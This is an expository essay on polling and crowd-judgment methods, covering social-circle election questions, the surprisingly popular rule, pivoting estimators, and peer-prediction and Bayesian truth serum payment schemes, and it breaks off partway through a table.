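The social-circle question does better than the intention question in every row, though the American and Dutch results need qualification. In 2016, Clinton beat Trump by 2.1 points in the national vote. The GfK social-circle answers put her ahead by 6.5 points, and the USC ones put Trump ahead by 3.9. In both polls, the intention question came closer to the true margin. Much of the social-circle question's advantage came from its better estimate of the vote for minor candidates, which matters less for predicting the winner.

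The social-circle question did better than the intention question at predicting individual states. In the USC poll, the social-circle answers pointed to the right winner in 77% of states and the intention answers in 61%. Only the USC social-circle answers gave Trump a majority in the Electoral College. In the 11 swing states, GfK's social-circle answers were right in nine and its intention answers in five. The samples were small, averaging 27 people per state for GfK and 44 for USC. Averages of ordinary state polls were right in 90% of all states.

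In the Netherlands, the overall improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and answers to the social-circle question greatly overestimated support for the Labour Party. Respondents expected 14.0% of their friends' votes to go to Labour, and their own intentions gave it 10.2%, but it received only 5.7%. The survey took place more than a month before the election, in which Labour fell from 38 seats to nine. Perhaps people knew which party their friends had always supported but had not yet heard that those friends were leaving it.

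Results were similarly mixed in the 2020 American election. Biden won the popular vote by about 4.5 points. *Election Polls Are More Accurate if They ask Participants How Others Will Vote*, by Galesic and Bruine de Bruin for USC Schaeffer, reports that the social-circle question predicted a lead of 3.4 points and the intention question a lead of 9.3. But both the social-circle question and a question about the respondent's state wrongly suggested that Trump would narrowly win the Electoral College. The survey had more than 4,000 participants, still too few to forecast individual states well.

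By 2025, Galesic had counted eight elections in which the social-circle question beat the intention question: the American elections of 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2024, and the four European ones in the table. Eight out of eight is a good record, though it comes from one research team, and 2016 counts as a success only when all the candidates are considered together. In both 2024 elections, the social-circle question did slightly worse than a question asking what percentage of all voters would choose each candidate.

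### Three explanations

Galesic and her colleagues give three reasons why the question might work. It may add information about people the poll missed, let respondents avoid admitting to an embarrassing choice, and pick up social pressure that will later change their votes.

The first has the best support. In the 2016 polls, the standard errors for Clinton's and Trump's shares were about a third smaller for social-circle answers than for intention answers. A standard error measures how much a result would vary from one sample to the next. The intention question would have needed a little over twice as many respondents to match that precision. This is a useful gain, but much less than eleven or twenty votes per person. A precise estimate can also be wrong, as the USC social-circle estimate for Trump was 3.3 points too high, more than three times its standard error.

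Asking about friends may help even more when the sample is biased. Suppose an electorate is evenly split but 60% of the people who answer a poll are Democrats. If each respondent reports on herself and one acquaintance chosen at random from the electorate, the average is 55% Democratic, which halves the bias. Ahlstrom-Vij found the same halving in computer simulations. The social-circle question kept an advantage even when simulated respondents mostly projected their own views and 90% of their friends agreed with them, but the advantage disappeared when 99% agreed.

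However, the simulations allow only mistakes that pull a respondent's answer towards her own vote. At worst, she gives the same answer she would give to the intention question, so the social-circle question could hardly do worse than the intention question. Ahlstrom-Vij did not simulate an electorate in which everybody overestimates the same party.

French estimates of turnout fit the first explanation too. In the first round, 75.8% of voters cast a valid vote. Respondents' own plans implied 89.6%, while their reports about friends implied 74.7%. People who answer polls are probably more eager to vote than their friends. They may also be ashamed to say they will stay at home, which would support the second explanation.

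There is little sign that embarrassment leads voters to hide their choice of candidate. If people were hiding their support for controversial candidates, the intention question should understate that support and the social-circle question should raise it. In the second round in France, Marine Le Pen got 33.9% of the vote, compared with 38.5% in respondents' own intentions and 35.8% in the social-circle answers. The intention question also overstated the vote for the populist Sweden Democrats. In the GfK poll, moving from intentions to social circles raised Clinton's share by four points and Trump's by half a point. The same change raised the Dutch populist party's share by a point, but the difference in accuracy could easily have been due to chance. All of these surveys were online, where no interviewer hears the answer, so embarrassment could matter more by telephone. USC Schaeffer suggests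 that Trump's supporters were more likely than Biden's to hide their intentions in 2020.

To test for social influence, Galesic and colleagues followed 1,263 people from August 2016 until just after the election. Changes in what people said about their friends' voting predicted later changes in their own intentions. These reports also helped predict how people eventually voted, even after controlling for their stated intentions. Expectations about who would win did not improve the prediction further.

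The timing suggests that friends influenced voters, but does not prove it. A voter drifting towards Trump might notice Trump supporters among her friends before she admits the change to a pollster. Any such influence could also have had only a small effect on the result in the last week. Of the 986 people who then intended to vote for Clinton or Trump, only 20 switched between them, 13 to Trump and seven to Clinton.

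### The neighbour polls of 2024

Questions about other people's votes briefly became famous after the 2024 election, when an anonymous French trader won a very large bet on Trump. Semafor's *What the polls got wrong after decisive Donald Trump win*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he had commissioned polls asking people who they thought their neighbours would vote for. He believed Trump's supporters were shy and that this question would reveal them.

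The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) observed in *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* that the public had only a journalist's report of a gambler's description of polls that nobody else had seen. Joe Nocera of The Free Press later published figures from the gambler's pollster, YouGov, in an article that Packer (2024) reposted as *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win*. In Michigan, respondents favoured Kamala Harris by 49% to 46% but expected their neighbours to favour Trump by 52% to 37%. The neighbour figures were almost the same in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Trump won each of the three states by less than two points, so the neighbour question named the right winner but missed the margin by about 13 points, while the intention question missed it by less than five.

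Gelman cites an earlier study by Carroll Glynn, which found that people tend to think their neighbours are more conservative than they are themselves. If that is still true, a neighbour question will lean Republican in any year. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed to a Fox News poll from October 2020 in which respondents favoured Biden by 10 points but thought their neighbours favoured Trump by 11. Biden won, so a trader who bet according to the neighbour question would have lost money.

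The trader's arithmetic was also risky. According to Nocera, he gave Trump a 60% chance in each of the three states, reasoned that Harris had at most a 10% chance of winning all three, and concluded that Trump had a 90% chance of winning the presidency. Multiplying the three probabilities is correct only if the states' results are independent. If the states always moved together, Harris's chance of winning all three would have been 40%.

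### When asking about others fails

Shared media information distorts expectations most in national races. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated their 14% from questions about single states, where the press offers less guidance. Their national figures show much more agreement than a model of independent informal polls predicts. In 1996, Bill Clinton got 54.7% of the two-party vote. The model implies that about 62% of people should have expected him to win, but 90% did. In 1980, Ronald Reagan got 55.3%, and only 46% expected him to win, compared with the 64% the model implies. Millions of people seem to have picked up the same impression, which was right in 1996 and wrong in 1980. The expectation question is therefore less trustworthy when nearly everyone predicts the same winner in a close race.

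Unrepresentative social circles are another cause of failure. They spoiled a test before the 2022 congressional elections, when the Marist College poll asked people how their friends, family and co-workers would vote. Gelman reports that the ordinary intention question showed the parties about level, while the question about social circles put Republicans 12 points ahead among registered voters and 16 points ahead among those certain to vote. Republicans won the national vote for the House of Representatives by about three points. Gelman suggests that Republicans may have been more open about their politics, or may have had larger circles of family and friends. People with many friends are counted in far more respondents' answers than people with few. Weighting the respondents to match the population does not correct this, because the distortion is among the people they describe.

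Finally, respondents may repeat the results of published polls. Gelman and Julia Azari made this objection to the winner question after the 2016 election, and that year's USC survey supports them. Respondents gave Clinton a 53% chance of winning and Trump 43%, but Trump led in their reports about their friends. Trump's victory does not prove a 43% forecast wrong, as Ahlstrom-Vij points out, but respondents appear to have based their forecasts on something other than their friends, and most published forecasts favoured Clinton. When respondents repeat the polls, a forecaster who averages their expectations with those polls counts the same evidence twice, and any error in the polls reappears in the expectations.

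## Correcting a majority by comparing votes with predicted votes

When many respondents share the same wrong impression, asking more people does not help. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to detect and correct such an error. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the other respondents will answer. The asker then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one whose share of the vote most exceeds its average predicted share.

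Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, perhaps because they remember only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in that state. A minority vote no, probably because they know that the capital is Harrisburg. The yes voters expect almost everyone to agree with them, and the no voters expect to be outnumbered. Since both groups predict a large yes vote, the actual yes vote falls short of the prediction. "No" is therefore the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. When the same people judged whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, the yes vote was higher than they had predicted, so the majority answer stood.

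In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes crowds in which some evidence is widely known and other evidence is known only to small groups. A vote counts the widely known evidence once for every person who has it, so that evidence can outweigh the rest. Much other research on crowds treats individual errors as random noise that averaging removes.

### Why the comparison works

In the reviewer example, 90% of reviewers approve a true claim and 60% approve a false one, so a large panel that goes by majority vote accepts every claim and is wrong about half of them. Convinced reviewers predict that 78% will approve, and unconvinced reviewers predict 66%.

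- If the claim is false, 60% approve. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 66 = 73%, so approval falls short and "false" is surprisingly popular.
- If the claim is true, 90% approve. The average prediction is 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 66 = 77%, so approval exceeds it and "true" is surprisingly popular.

To see why this is no accident, let p be the probability that a reviewer gives to the claim being true. She predicts an approval rate, in per cent, of

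90p + 60(1 − p)

Unless she is certain, her prediction lies strictly between 60% and 90%. Actual approval is therefore below every reviewer's prediction if the claim is false (60%) and above every prediction if it is true (90%). *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) gives the same result as a general ordering for two states and two signals, which in this example is 60 < 66 < 78 < 90.

The argument works for any value of p, so reviewers could disagree about how many claims are true, provided they agree on the 90% and the 60% and still vote according to their impressions. Prelec and colleagues point out that respondents may also take a shortcut and predict the vote only for the state they think more likely. Convinced reviewers would then predict 90% and unconvinced ones 60%. The average prediction would be 78% for a false claim and 87% for a true one, and the rule would still be right in both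 cases.

For these reviewers, the rule raises the threshold for approval from 50% to 75%. If a share v of them approve, the average prediction is 66 + 12v per cent, and approval exceeds that only when v is above 75%. The asker doesn't need to know the right threshold, because the predictions determine it. With a panel of ten, chance can still cause errors. The rule would accept a false claim 17% of the time and reject a true one 7% of the time, while a majority vote would accept a false claim 63% of the time.

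The general theorem for two possible answers makes these assumptions:

- There are two possible states of the world, one for each answer.
- Given the state, respondents' signals are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Respondents share a common prior, know how likely each signal is in each state, and apply Bayes' rule correctly.
- Each votes for the answer she thinks more likely. (A different cutoff also works if everyone uses it.)
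- The panel is so large that chance plays no part, and not everyone votes for the correct answer.

Prelec and colleagues prove that respondents will then, on average, underestimate the vote for the correct answer. The proof first shows that an answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

(vote share if right) ÷ (vote share if wrong) = (odds of being right, given a vote for it) ÷ (prior odds of being right)

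People vote for an answer when their evidence favours it more than the other voters' evidence does, so the ratio is above one. For the reviewers it is 1.5 ÷ 1, which matches 90 ÷ 60. The rest of the proof is the argument that predictions lie between the two vote shares.

### Why confidence is not enough

Giving more weight to confident respondents does not always correct a wrong majority. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the correct answer, even with an unlimited number of perfect reasoners.

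Suppose a second group of reviewers sees claims of which only a third are true, and that a true claim convinces 60% of them and a false one 20%. By Bayes' rule, a convinced reviewer gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and an unconvinced one gives it 20%, exactly as in the original example. A true claim in this group and a false claim in the original group both receive 60% approval, with the same confidence on each side, so any formula based on votes and confidence must produce the same result for both, even though only one is true. But the new reviewers predict 38% approval on average, so 60% is surprisingly high, while the original reviewers predicted 73%.

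### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions whose answers they already knew.

| Task | Respondents | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city the state capital? | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 people from MIT, in separate studies | 50 in each study |
| General knowledge, true or false | 39 Mechanical Turk workers | 80 |
| Is this skin lesion benign or malignant? | 25 dermatologists | 80 images |
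| Is this artwork worth more than $30,000? | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students, in separate studies | 90 in each study |

Across all 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On items where respondents also gave their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. (The paper reports 290 such items, although the three studies it lists as measuring confidence add up to 210.) It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

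The rule helped most on state capitals, where it made 48% fewer errors than the majority. These questions suit the rule unusually well because every statement named the state's largest city, which is the capital in only 17 of the 50 states, so many of them invited the same mistake as the Philadelphia question. Prelec and colleagues also selected the general knowledge questions, using pilot surveys to find ones that the majority would get wrong about half the time, yet the rule reduced errors on these by only 14%. On ordinary questions, the majority would make fewer errors for the rule to correct.

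The art study shows what the rule does when experts are too cautious. Few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so someone who does not recognise a piece has good reason to guess low. A typical professional had about a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, so the majority called such a work expensive only about 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias.

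All these panels were small, and the theorem assumes a very large one. In simulations with perfect reasoners, majority voting was already right 86% of the time. Prelec and colleagues found that a study with 50 questions and 30 respondents would show a statistically significant advantage for their rule only about 40% of the time. If the rule fails to beat the majority in a single small study, that is therefore weak evidence against the rule.

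### Later tests

The surprisingly popular rule has continued to work well on state capitals. Wilkening and colleagues collected a new set of answers from 89 people for *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (2022), and Zhang, Jahani and colleagues used it to compare several methods in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (2025). The majority was wrong about 24 of the 50 capitals, while the rule was wrong about no more than seven. The same data set includes 500 true-or-false science statements at five levels of difficulty, which are closer to ordinary questions. The majority got 114 of these wrong and the rule got 81 wrong, 29% fewer.

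Forecasts of future events are a harder test. Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games* (2018) applied the rule to predictions for the 256 American football games of one regular season, made by Mechanical Turk workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about the sport. The rule predicted 170 games correctly, slightly fewer than the majority did. The original article reported 174, slightly more than the majority, because of a coding error that was fixed in a corrigendum.

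In one game, only 22% of respondents picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, but the average prediction was that 20% would. The rule therefore selected the Browns, who lost. Because the rule depends only on which side exceeded its predicted share, a two-percentage-point difference among a few dozen people at most overturned a lopsided vote.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three larger, preregistered tests. Students predicted football games, Mechanical Turk workers predicted 2018 US midterm races, and a group made up mostly of basketball fans from online forums predicted basketball games. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight for comparison. "Tested experts" are people who scored well on a knowledge quiz.

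| Events and respondents | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| 216 football games, tested experts | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| 110 election races, everyone | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| 110 election races, self-described experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 86.4 |
| 110 election races, tested experts | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
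| 465 basketball games, basketball fans | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

The rule did worse than a simple majority among the students and much worse among self-described political experts. It did better than the majority among both groups of tested experts and the basketball fans, but only by a total of 12.5 correct predictions out of 791, counting a tie as half. FiveThirtyEight did better than the rule in every comparison.

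One reason to expect weaker results here is that the theorem assumes a large enough panel's pooled evidence would settle the question, as it would for a state capital. No amount of evidence can settle the result of a football game before kick-off. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking instead which outcome is more likely given current evidence, which does have an answer before the game. But the more likely team often loses, so even a method that always picked it would be wrong about many games.

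### From votes to estimates

Many questions call for a number, such as a cost, a date or a probability. Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, extended the idea to these cases with a method called pivoting. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts the average of everybody else's estimates. If f is the average estimate and g is the average prediction, the simplest version, minimal pivoting, gives

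f + (f − g) = 2f − g

Suppose a large panel must estimate how long a building project will take, and the true answer is 20 months. Everyone has read the same published estimate of 10 months. Each panellist also has private evidence that is imprecise but correct on average, and gives it the same weight as the published estimate. A typical panellist's private evidence points to 20 months, so she answers 15. She therefore expects the others' private evidence to average 15 months. Since they have also read the published estimate, she predicts that their answers will average (10 + 15) ÷ 2 = 12.5 months.

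The panel's average is 15 months, and it would still be 15 with a million members, because every member gives half the weight to the same published figure. Pivoting moves the estimate away from the average prediction of the others' answers, 12.5 months, to 2 × 15 − 12.5 = 17.5 months.

That is better than 15 but still too low. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes doubling the correction, which gives 3f − 2g, or exactly 20 months. The ideal correction is (f − g) ÷ pw, where p is the share of respondents who have private evidence and w is the weight they give it. The asker usually knows neither number. The table shows the building example for different values of w when everyone has private evidence.

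| Weight on private evidence | Average estimate | Average prediction | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 10.4 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 15.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 90% | 19.0 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 20.8 |

In the last row the neutral pivot overshoots but is still slightly closer to 20 than the plain average. Rilling proves that, under the model's assumptions, doubling is the largest correction whose expected squared error never exceeds that of a large crowd's plain average.

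Rilling compared the methods on twelve existing data sets. The neutral pivot had a smaller root mean squared error than the plain average in all twelve and was the best of seven methods in eight. It reduced the error by about 30% in one set of experiments on biased coins, 12% for grocery prices and 9% for calories in pictured food. Sports forecasts again gained the least, with a reduction of 3% or less for college basketball games.

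These formulas assume that respondents combine their evidence sensibly. In Palley and Soll's experiments, people saw some flips of a biased coin and estimated its chance of landing heads. But their estimates and their predictions of others' estimates were both systematically too close to 50%, probably because people are used to fair coins. Minimal pivoting therefore helped most when the true chance was close to 50% and least when it was close to 0% or 100%.

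Other methods use the same two questions differently. Rilling describes one by Peker, called surprising overshoot, which finds the percentage of respondents who predicted too high an average. If 30% did, it takes the estimate at the 70th percentile as the answer. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (2020), Martinie, Wilkening and Howe look for the individuals who seem best informed when nobody has a track record.

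Zhang and colleagues propose a method that is easier to explain. It divides the panel into those who think a statement is true and those who think it is false, then takes the answer of whichever group better predicts the panel's average probability. In their example, two people think a statement is false and predict an average of 55%, while four think it is true and predict 75%. The actual average is 60%, so the answer is "false". The method got two of the 50 state capitals wrong, and 79 of the 500 science statements, about as many as the surprisingly popular rule. Their proof that it works assumes that people who are right tend to predict others better, which is most of what they need to prove. The assumption held on average in both data sets, but it may not hold for a new question.

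### Where the comparison goes wrong

All these methods depend on respondents having some idea of what others will say. People who find the prediction too hard may just write 50%. If everyone did this, the surprisingly popular answer would be the majority answer. In the reviewer example, the rule would start accepting false claims once about 57% of the reviewers wrote 50%. Something like this probably happened with the general knowledge questions, where 56% of individual predictions were between 40% and 60%, compared with 19% among the art professionals.

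A prejudice about other people does more damage than ignorance, because it can overturn a correct majority. In the 2024 neighbour polls, Michigan respondents narrowly favoured Harris but thought that their neighbours strongly favoured Trump. Treating those answers as votes and predicted votes would make Harris surprisingly popular, so the rule would pick her in a state she lost. This is not a proper test of the rule, because respondents gave their voting intentions rather than judging who would win, and were asked about neighbours rather than fellow respondents. But if people generally overestimate how conservative others are, the rule will be biased towards less conservative answers on any question where political leaning affects the answer.

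The assumption of two states can also fail for a yes-or-no question, and the rule can then do worse than an ordinary majority vote. Suppose that a tenth of all claims are true but so technical that they convince only 55% of reviewers, fewer than a false claim does, while the other true claims convince 90%. When one of the technical claims comes up, every reviewer predicts an approval rate between 55% and 90%. Actual approval is 55%, below the predictions, so the rule rejects a true claim that the majority would have accepted.

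With more than two possible answers, several may get more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues deal with this by giving each answer k the score

V(k) = (share voting for k) × Σᵢ [(vote for i predicted by k's voters) ÷ (vote for k predicted by i's voters)]

where the sum runs over all the answers, including k itself. The answer with the highest score wins. For a false claim in the reviewer example, "false" scores 0.4 × (66/22 + 1) = 1.6, and "true" scores 0.6 × (1 + 22/66) = 0.8. The scores are proportional to the probabilities that the two groups of voters give to the correct answer, here 80% and 40%, although the asker does not know which answer that is.

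The formula works only if the people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. Suppose A is correct. If A's supporters give it a 40% chance, while B's supporters give A 45% and B 55%, the formula picks B. IESE Insight describes an alternative by the economist Mueller-Frank and co-authors, which uses the population mean and allows any number of outcomes.

Rankings are harder still, because each order counts as a separate answer. Ten items have more than 3.6 million orders, and nobody can predict how votes will divide among them. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) therefore asks people for only part of a ranking and a simpler prediction, then combines the responses.

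None of this helps when respondents have no evidence. If 75% of reviewers would accept a claim whether or not it is true, they will all predict 75%. The actual share will be slightly above or below that by chance, and the rule will pick an answer based on that difference. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) partly addresses this with a model that allows for noise in people's predictions and reports a probability for each answer instead of only a winner. The model cannot correct for misleading evidence, because a small group who believe a false rumour, and know that few others do, can give the same votes and predictions as a small group who know the capital of Pennsylvania.

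The theorem also assumes that everyone answers honestly, but the rule gives nobody a reason to. Some of Prelec and colleagues' respondents could earn bonuses for correct answers and accurate predictions, but paying for correct answers requires knowing the ground truth. A respondent who wants a particular answer to win can vote for it and then predict that hardly anyone else will. In the reviewer example, if 17% of the panel approved a false claim and predicted 0% approval instead of 78%, the average prediction would fall from 73% to just under 60%. The panel would then accept the claim even though no votes had changed. Prelec and colleagues recommend guarding against this with the Bayesian truth serum, which pays respondents for both their answers and their predictions.

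## Paying for honest answers to a single question

An editor can give reviewers a reason to be honest by paying them. But without ground truth, the payment can depend only on what the reviewers report.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme is to pay a reviewer a bonus whenever her verdict matches that of another reviewer, whom the editor picks at random. In the reviewer example, an unconvinced reviewer expects 66% of the others to find the claim convincing. If the others report honestly, she gets the bonus 66% of the time by approving and 34% by rejecting, so she approves. Convinced reviewers approve as well, so the editor pays every bonus and receives an approval for every claim, true or false.

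Computer scientists call this output agreement. Its best-known use is the ESP Game, in which two strangers see the same picture, type words that describe it and score points when they type the same word. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably can't tell one kind of lynx from another.

Waggoner and Chen found that what such payments can elicit is common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. They prove that output agreement can have an equilibrium in which everyone gives the answer that follows from common knowledge and anyone who gives a different answer earns less. Two people looking at a photograph of a dog both know that the other sees a dog, so they type "dog". Reviewers' impressions are private, so their common knowledge consists only of the background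 figures, which favour approving every claim. Common knowledge also depends on the group, so two zoologists might well agree on "Iberian lynx".

Players who reason carefully about each other can do even worse than this. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, two players must say whether the answer is A or B, and they earn a point if they agree. There are three possible situations:

- Situation 1 (40% likely): the answer is A.
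- Situation 2 (35% likely): the answer is B.
- Situation 3 (25% likely): the answer is B.

The first player always learns whether the answer is A or B. The second player can recognise only situation 3. In the other two, she thinks A slightly more likely and says A. When the first player learns that the answer is B, he thinks situation 2 more likely than situation 3, so he expects her to say A and says A himself. She can foresee this, so she says A even in situation 3, where both players know that the answer is B.

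Oddly, as Lehmann notes, a strong enough false consensus effect can make output agreement produce honest answers. An unconvinced reviewer would then expect the others to reject the claim, so she would reject it herself.

### Turning a verdict into a forecast

In peer prediction, Miller and colleagues still compare the reviewer with another reviewer but no longer pay for agreement. The reviewer still gives only a verdict. The editor uses the background figures to work out how likely an honest reviewer who gave that verdict would think a colleague is to approve, which is 78% after an approval and 66% after a rejection. The editor then scores this forecast against the colleague's actual verdict with a proper scoring rule.

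With the logarithmic score, the payments are:

| Reviewer's verdict | Colleague approves | Colleague rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | ln 0.78 = −0.248 | ln 0.22 = −1.514 |
| Reject | ln 0.66 = −0.416 | ln 0.34 = −1.079 |

If the colleague is honest, a convinced reviewer expects

0.78 × (−0.248) + 0.22 × (−1.514) = −0.527

for approving and −0.561 for rejecting. An unconvinced reviewer expects −0.641 for rejecting and −0.679 for approving. Honesty is best for both, because an honest verdict leads the editor to submit exactly the forecast that the reviewer believes. She doesn't have to calculate anything herself, as long as she trusts the editor to do it correctly.

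Under these payments, a reviewer does best to approve if she expects more than about 72% of her colleagues to approve. Under output agreement the threshold was 50%, and both kinds of reviewer expected more approval than that. Peer prediction moves the threshold between their two expectations, 66% and 78%. This is possible only if reviewers with different impressions have different expectations about their colleagues, a condition that Miller et al. call stochastic relevance.

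The scores are all negative, but the editor can add a constant so that no reviewer has to pay. For reviewers who dislike risk, Miller and colleagues suggest paying them in lottery tickets, so that the score sets the chance of winning a fixed prize.

The editor can also multiply the scores to make careful work worthwhile, but in the reviewer example the multiplier has to be very large. Someone who approves every claim without reading it expects a score of −0.565, and reading and reporting honestly raises that to −0.555, a gain of less than one hundredth of a point. If reading takes an hour that the reviewer values at $50, the editor must pay about $5,300 per point. The reviewer's pay for approving a claim would then vary by about $6,700 depending on one colleague's verdict. If the editor never charges anyone, the average review would cost about $5,100.

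Miller and colleagues offer two ways to limit this. The editor can score each reviewer against several others and pay the average, which makes each reviewer's pay less erratic. With at least three reviewers, the editor can also subtract from each reviewer's score the score of another reviewer whose result the first can't influence. The payments then add up to zero, although some reviewers will lose money.

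### When everyone approves

If every reviewer approves every claim, each earns −0.248, more than the −0.555 that honest reviewers average. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because a reviewer who rejected a claim while the others approved it would earn only −0.416. Always rejecting is also an equilibrium, but each reviewer then earns only −1.079.

Waggoner and Chen show that the problem is very general, and they found no existing scheme that escaped it. If nobody else's answer depends on what they have seen, a respondent's own signal doesn't help her predict their answers, so she has no reason to use it. Everyone is then in effect playing a game without private information. John Nash proved that any such game with a finite number of players and possible answers has an equilibrium, and in this one nobody uses their signal.

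If the payments add up to zero, reviewers who all approve everything earn nothing, which is also what honest reviewers earn on average. But approving everything still saves them the trouble of reading.

Reviewers may also stop reporting honestly without colluding. If more than about 18% of a reviewer's colleagues approve everything, she expects over 72% approval even when the claim leaves her unconvinced, so approving it pays her more. Researchers have suggested adding a few trusted reviewers who always report honestly, but a few are enough only if the editor pays solely for comparisons with them. The multiplier must then rise to make up for the comparisons that pay nothing. If the editor pays for all comparisons and everyone else approves everything, about 82% of the comparisons in this example would have to be with trusted reviewers before honest reporting paid more.

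### What the editor has to know

Peer prediction relies on the editor's forecasts of 78% and 66%, which come from the common prior. Miller and colleagues propose estimating such figures from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular. If past reviewers were honest without the payments, the payments are unnecessary, and if they were dishonest, their ratings give the wrong figures.

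Reviewers may also disagree with the editor's figures. One reviewer might think that 80% of claims are true, not 50%. When a claim doesn't convince her, she still gives it a 50% chance of being true and expects 75% of her colleagues to approve it. That is above the 72% threshold, so she does better by approving the claim, even though it didn't convince her.

Expertise can have the same effect. Suppose a reviewer finds a fatal flaw so subtle that she expects 80% of her colleagues to miss it. She would earn −0.548 by answering honestly and −0.502 by approving, so she does better by hiding the flaw. Miller and colleagues compare such people to the yes-men in economist Canice Prendergast's model, who tell the boss what they expect the boss to think. They propose asking separately about anything that might help a reviewer predict the others. On a panel of economists and computer scientists, for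 example, each member would rate a proposal from both points of view.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, removes the editor's need to know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. In a large panel, someone who gives answer k earns

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the share of the panel that gives answer j, pⱼ is the share she predicted, and yⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.) The first term is the information score, which is positive if her answer is more common than the panel predicted. The second is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. On average, it is highest when she predicts what she really expects.

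When a claim in the reviewer example is false, 60% of an honest panel predict 78% approval and 40% predict 66%. The geometric means are

- approval: 0.78^0.6 × 0.66^0.4 = 0.730
- rejection: 0.22^0.6 × 0.34^0.4 = 0.262

The actual shares are 60% and 40%, so approving earns ln(0.60/0.730), about −0.20, and rejecting earns ln(0.40/0.262), about +0.42. The remaining entries in the table, for a true claim, are calculated the same way.

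| Information score | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +0.16 | −0.20 |
| Reject | −0.83 | +0.42 |

A reviewer does best by answering honestly, whether or not the claim convinces her. A convinced reviewer gives the claim a 60% chance of being true, so she expects +0.02 for approving and −0.33 for rejecting. An unconvinced reviewer gives it a 20% chance, so she expects −0.12 for approving and +0.17 for rejecting.

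The reason is that people expect their own impression to be more common than others expect it to be. An unconvinced reviewer expects 34% of the panel to reject the claim. She knows that other unconvinced reviewers will also predict 34% and convinced ones only 22%, so she expects the panel as a whole to underestimate rejections. A convinced reviewer likewise expects the panel to underestimate approvals.

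In a large panel, the serum gives a stronger incentive to read than peer prediction does. A reviewer who doesn't read, approves everything and predicts 75% approval expects a score of −0.08, while honest reviewers average zero. This difference is almost nine times as large as in peer prediction, because a single colleague's verdict depends mostly on chance, while a large panel's vote differs clearly between true and false claims.

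The information and prediction scores always cancel out when averaged over the whole panel, so reviewers cannot all gain by lying together. But they can still avoid the work. If everyone ignores the claim, approves it with 75% probability and predicts 75% approval, everyone scores zero and nobody gains by changing.

The respondents must still share a common prior, even though the editor doesn't need to know it. Their signals must be independent given the truth, and each signal must lead to a different set of beliefs. Waggoner and Chen point out that an editor who doesn't know the prior also learns less. In peer prediction, the editor can use the known figures to work out how likely a claim is to be true. With the serum, the editor learns how common each answer is, but not what the answers imply about the claim.

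The logarithms can also make penalties and rewards infinite. Someone who predicts 0% approval, perhaps to make approval look surprisingly popular, receives an infinite penalty if anyone approves. This should deter her, but an editor couldn't collect the penalty. Her prediction would also reduce the geometric mean of the predictions to zero, giving everyone who approved an infinite reward.

### Small panels and private beliefs

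With only a few respondents, the serum can reward lying. Prelec's formula for small panels in effect adds an imaginary vote for each answer, so that no share is zero. In a panel of three, these votes pull the shares so close to 50% that the rarer answer usually looks surprisingly common. A convinced reviewer would expect total information scores of about −0.55 for approving and +0.94 for rejecting. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give a similar example and add that the number of respondents the serum needs depends on the respondents' common prior, which the editor doesn't know.

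Their own version works with three or more people, but only for questions with two answers. To score the first reviewer's verdict, the editor starts with the second reviewer's prediction and raises it if the first reviewer approves or lowers it if she rejects. The size of the change is the distance from the prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. The editor then treats the result as the first reviewer's forecast of the third reviewer's verdict and scores it with a version of the Brier score.

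| Second reviewer predicts | Forecast if first approves | Forecast if first rejects | First reviewer's belief if convinced | First reviewer's belief if unconvinced |
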